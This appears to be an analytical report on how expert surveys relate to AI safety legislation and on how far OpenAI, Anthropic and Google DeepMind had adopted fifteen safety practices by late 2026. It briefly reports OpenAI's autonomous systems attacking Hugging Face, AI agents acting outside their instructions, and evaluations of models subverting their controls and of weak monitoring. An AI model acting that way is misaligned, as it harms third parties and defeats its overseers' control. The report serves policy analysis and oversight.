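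Neither survey asked whether developers would act without a law. The employees' open letter does address that question, although the employees who wrote it were self-selected. Events around SB 1047 also suggest that people who support safety practices voluntarily may not support a mandate. KQED, a California broadcaster, reported that prominent people in the AI industry, many of whom had raised safety concerns themselves, were dismissing the worries behind the bill as science fiction.

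A person may support a practice but oppose a law requiring it, or the reverse. Someone who wants developers to commission audits may fear that a law would lock in a testing method that soon becomes outdated. Someone else may think it unwise for one company to delay a release for an audit while its rivals go ahead, but support a rule that delays them all.

The thresholds survey comes closest to measuring support for legal enforcement. Its participants agreed that governments should be able to enforce the actions that thresholds require. This result supports giving governments that power, but not necessarily creating a legal duty to commission audits or appoint a chief risk officer.

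The same survey suggests that the fourth premise is harder to satisfy, because participants were much more confident that thresholds should have consequences than about how to set them. The use of training compute was disputed in the debate over SB 1047. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be equally dangerous. Participants in the thresholds survey also opposed relying on compute alone, but they tended to support using it to select systems for closer examination, which is roughly how the bill used it. The survey results appeared almost a year after Newsom vetoed the bill, too late for either side to cite them.

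None of the main surveys supports the last premise. Suppose a law requiring audits cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. The expected benefit is $10 million a year ($10 billion × 0.001). On these figures, the law is worthwhile if audits and delays cost $4 million a year, but not if they cost $40 million. In both cases, every specialist could correctly "strongly agree" that audits reduce the risk.

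A legislator might still accept the law at the higher cost, since a disaster could cause harm that can't be measured in money. That would be a value judgement, which the survey respondents weren't asked to make.

### How opponents used expert disagreement

Opponents of SB 1047 also cited experts. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, led a business coalition against the bill. It publicised a critical commentary by a well-known computer scientist and a letter from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California.

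These objections are good evidence that experts disagreed about SB 1047, but they don't show what proportion opposed it. They also don't show whether the critics disliked safety testing itself, because a researcher could support every popular practice in the 2023 survey and still consider this bill badly written.

Other objections didn't depend on expert opinion. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would need "substantial upfront investment" in compliance before they knew whether a product was viable. It also complained that developers would have to certify a model's safety before testing it.

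The cost objection is a fair challenge to the fifth premise, and the specialist surveys can't be used to answer it. The complaint about certification is overstated, at least for the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, because developers could still train a model they couldn't certify as safe if they put safeguards in place and no unreasonable risk remained.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but said that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Surveys of opinion would have done little to satisfy him. They can help identify which safeguards deserve testing, but testing an audit method on real models would provide better evidence that the method finds dangerous abilities than a survey would.

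Polls can ask about a specific law directly, as AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) did with members of the public. It described the bill and gave supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with critics' worry that such laws would burden small and open-source developers most. The bill was supported by 59% of respondents and opposed by 20%, while 22% were unsure. The question was a short summary of a complicated bill, but it included an argument against it. Asking specialists a similar question would show how many of those who favour a practice also favour a particular law requiring it.

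### Organisers who also campaign

The Future of Life Institute has been involved at several points in these debates. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which the Assembly's 2025 briefing quotes. It hosts the poll on SB 1047 on its website, and the UK government thanks it for contributing to the safety processes paper. It also employed three of the systemic-risk survey's six authors, including the lead author.

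Uuk and colleagues disclose these affiliations on the first page of their paper, but a newcomer wouldn't know from an affiliation alone that the institute campaigns on AI policy.

The first page also has a footnote about another author, Rishi Bommasani, who was involved in drafting the EU's codes of practice for general-purpose AI. It says that the research began before this involvement and is "entirely unrelated" to it. The paper argues that research on effective safeguards should inform those codes, but the footnote does not address whether the study could have shaped Bommasani's advice.

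An organiser's views could influence which measures a survey includes, how it describes them and whom it invites, but they don't make the answers false. The policy recommendations call for the most caution because they go beyond what respondents said. The experts judged that incident reports and audits would reduce risk if the law already required them. The authors, not the experts, concluded that regulators should impose such a law.

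## How many of the 2023 practices have developers adopted?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all adopted four of 15 practices drawn from the top, middle and bottom of the 2023 ranking. They assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, publish results of their risk assessments, and keep the weights of their most powerful models private. Most of the other 11 practices are only partly in place, and a practice's popularity in the survey does not reliably predict whether it is one of them.

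### Fifteen practices compared

A company has adopted a practice if, for its most capable models, it regularly does the main thing described in the 2023 statement. It has partly adopted a practice if it does so only occasionally, in a weaker form or under certain conditions. "Not adopted" means the company's own policy doesn't go as far as the practice, and "unclear" means the public evidence is not enough to decide. These ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could place several of them one step higher or lower.

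The ranks, average scores and most of the 2023 positions come from Schuett and colleagues. The last three columns describe late 2026.

| Practice | Rank | Mean | May 2023 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1 | 1.9 | Under way | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 2 | 1.9 | Under way | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
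| Third-party model audits | 3 | 1.8 | Planned at OpenAI | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reporting safety incidents | 10 | 1.7 | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Pausing if dangerous capabilities appear | 16 | 1.6 | No settled rule | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Publishing risk assessments | 22 | 1.4–1.5 | Some examples | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Security that can withstand states | 25 | 1.4 | Unclear | Unclear | Not adopted | Unclear |
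| Board risk committee | 26 | 1.4 | None known | Adopted | Partly | Unclear |
| Chief risk officer | 27 | 1.4 | None known | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Staged release | 34 | 1.3 | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| No unsafe release of weights | 37 | 1.3 | Top models closed | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Treating internal use like external release | 45 | 1.0 | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly |
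| Notifying a state before deployment | 46 | 0.9 | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Scrutiny by rival developers | 48 | 0.7 | None known | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 49 | 0.6 | No known rule | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |

There is less evidence for Meta and xAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside evaluators assessed AI agents that developers use internally. Meta took part, along with the three companies in the table, and each participant gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models. xAI did not take part.

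### Testing and publishing the results

Tests for dangerous capabilities are now routine. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In a questionnaire published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links safeguards to what a model can do.

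Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing its reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The 2023 statement on publishing risk assessments also included this kind of justification.

A published risk assessment can still be weak evidence of safety. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

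An outside review of the Risk Report two editions later, published in August 2026, was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

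This review was relatively light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Better access may not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against an accounting standard, but there is no comparable standard for auditing a claim that a model is safe, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

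### Auditors inside the companies

Third-party audits ranked third in the 2023 survey. At the time, OpenAI had announced plans for such audits, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. All three companies have since used outside testers. For example, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained an assessment from Apollo Research before releasing the model in November 2025.

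A more demanding form of audit began in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also cannot assess risks that depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

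In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, but the resulting programmes differ considerably.

| | Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
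| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | An agreed scope for each group, with no access to internal Slack messages |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Limits on which employees assessors may talk to |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

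Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), lists customer data and details of model architecture among the redaction categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

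The four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have narrower tasks. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers can judge how much its findings cover.

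Critics pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

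Anthropic's arrangement has also been criticised, mainly over METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their power, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

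METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had extensive access to private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in METR's accompanying report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. White (2026) replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

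Audits also remain optional in important cases. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, which it defines as being able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A company trust that elects much of Anthropic's board can also request a review. Anthropic gives one auditor unusually deep access, but in September 2026 *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

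### Have companies weakened their promises to pause?

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published four months after the 2023 survey, Anthropic committed to pause training temporarily if its progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer quotes the original wording and reports that version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

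Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide recommendations] unilaterally."

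It still promises to delay development in two situations:

1. Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it at least matches their protections.

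A single careless competitor can make both promises lapse. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards is two months behind. The first promise wouldn't apply because the rival will soon catch up, and the second wouldn't because the rival isn't safe. Presumably, this is when many of the 2023 respondents would most have wanted a pause.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. But a company has that freedom without any policy, and the earlier commitment was meant to limit Anthropic's discretion. Semafor reports that a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

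OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already included a similar exception, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

How companies act under pressure may matter more than these clauses. Cotra notes that after the incidents of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. This was closer to the 2023 practice than anything their policies required. But they slowed only one stage of training, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough.

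### Security and risk officers

Security that can withstand states is the only one of the 15 practices that no company has visibly achieved. The standard in the 2023 statement was protection that would eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. Anthropic's policy includes roughly "SL4" for the most dangerous models, but only as a recommendation for the industry as a whole. This level, defined by RAND, should stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable cyber powers but not their top-priority ones.

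Anthropic's own commitments include research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers", and it had launched those projects by April 2026. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its most capable models at the time, which has since excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders as well as by insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers at that level came mostly from many people misusing a model, and much less from theft by the few employees capable of it.

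In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no sign of a board risk committee or a chief risk officer at any developer. OpenAI has since set up a Safety and Security Committee of board members, which in 2024 gained the power to delay a release. Anthropic sends its Risk Reports to the board and the trust, and both must approve a report if Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is that other companies' models already create the same danger.

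Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on developing and deploying models and handles reports that the company has broken its policy. The role resembles a chief risk officer's but covers only a single policy on catastrophic risk, and the officer shares the final decision on each Risk Report with the chief executive. Reports of a breach that concern the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. A company could pass such a review with a badly reasoned risk assessment if the required people approved it on time.

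### Releases, rivals and internal use

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest example of a company holding back a large increase in capability. Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

Under Schuett and colleagues' stricter statement, developers should not deploy models "much more capable than any existing models" at all. Anthropic deployed this model to a small group. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The release therefore fits the 2023 practice of staged deployment better than the practice of avoiding jumps in capability.

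Governments have also started to influence releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their hacking abilities. Notifying a government before deployment had relatively weak support in 2023, but it has become more common, mainly because governments now see powerful models as a security matter.

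Scrutiny by rivals ranked even lower, but OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of it in 2025 by testing each other's models in simulated high-stakes situations. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that such tests work better when organisations compare findings, because no single team can explore all the useful ideas. The 2023 statement called for access before deployment, but these models were already public.

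All three companies keep the weights of their most powerful models closed. Before OpenAI released the weights of its smaller gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harmful purposes, and METR published a summary of its review of the method. Starting in July 2023, after the survey, Meta by contrast released the weights of its leading Llama models.

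Developers pay more attention to internal use of their models than they did, though less than to public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews models before using them internally. Its policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. By then employees may have been using the model for weeks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its own safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

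### What independent scorecards found

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies across many practices. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, and that Anthropic led in five of six domains. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole still did badly on existential threats. In the same week, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review found leading companies backing away from some safety protocols.

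A scorecard compares companies with each other, so the top company can still fall short of what specialists want. The index also relies partly on companies' answers to a questionnaire, and its publisher campaigns for stricter AI policy. The experts' reservations about Anthropic included its work with the military, a subject that none of the 50 practices in the 2023 survey covered.

### What the law now requires

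Several popular practices are no longer entirely voluntary.

- **The EU AI Act.** Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines a year later.
- **California's SB 53.** Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects whistleblowers.
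- **New York's RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU law. Companies that follow it are expected to get independent outside evaluations in many cases and to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, for example to a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

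The laws are weaker on the practices that burden companies most. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any. It also doesn't set a capability level at which they must pause. The laws do require companies to report serious incidents to governments, but companies don't have to report the ordinary near misses covered by the 2023 statement or tell each other about incidents.

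SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The threat of a fine makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles its duties under the law in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so California may not be able to enforce the promises in that policy.

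### Did high scores predict adoption?

Companies have adopted the practices that specialists ranked higher only slightly more than the others. All three companies have fully adopted two of the five highest-ranked practices in the table, one of the middle five and one of the bottom five. With only 15 practices and debatable classifications, a difference of one practice means little. Two companies have tried scrutiny by rivals, which specialists scored at 0.7, but none has shown that it is secure against states, a practice they scored at 1.4.

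Whether a practice had already begun is a better guide to its adoption. Work on all four fully adopted practices had clearly begun before the survey. Developers were already assessing risks and working on dangerous capability evaluations, OpenAI had published a risk assessment with GPT-4, and all three companies kept their top models' weights closed. No practice that companies had yet to begin in May 2023 is now fully in place at all three.

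Expense and competition help to explain what happened to the rest. Keeping weights closed protects a company's product as well as the public, and a risk assessment costs little compared with training a model. A long pause could lose a company its lead, and security against state attackers is expensive and would slow researchers down. Anthropic treats both as steps the industry should take together. Participants in the 2023 workshop had predicted this problem, saying that developers might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did too.

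But the burden of a practice doesn't fully explain whether developers adopt it. Anthropic agreed to give six outsiders access to internal tools, which is intrusive and commercially risky. Its October announcement followed weeks of reports about AI agents acting outside their instructions. An embarrassing failure can make a burdensome practice worthwhile, because a developer that doesn't adopt it may face stricter regulation or lose customers.

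### Why adoption doesn't show that the survey worked

Schuett and colleagues hoped developers would compare their practices with the list and adopt any they were missing. Some developers may have done so. At least 12 respondents worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic and could have shared the ideas with their colleagues.

The timing is weak evidence that the survey influenced companies, however, because many of its 50 statements came from things companies already did or had announced. A survey about practices that are already spreading will seem to predict their adoption even if it influences nobody. Laws, incidents and competition also changed companies' behaviour between 2023 and 2026.

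Respondents also suggested practices of their own, and several have spread even though the survey never measured support for them. One respondent wanted developers to use system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, and these now accompany major releases. Another wanted companies to track how well models can automate AI research, which Anthropic's policy now requires. A third wanted protection for whistleblowers, which is now law in California. If practices without a score spread about as readily as those with one, the scores probably weren't why companies adopted practices. This comparison is rough, because the suggestions appeared in the same paper and developers could have read them there.

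Evidence from inside the companies would show the survey's influence more directly. Examples would be a 2023 memo that cited the survey as a reason for hiring an auditor, or a company's decision to drop a planned practice after seeing how little support it had.
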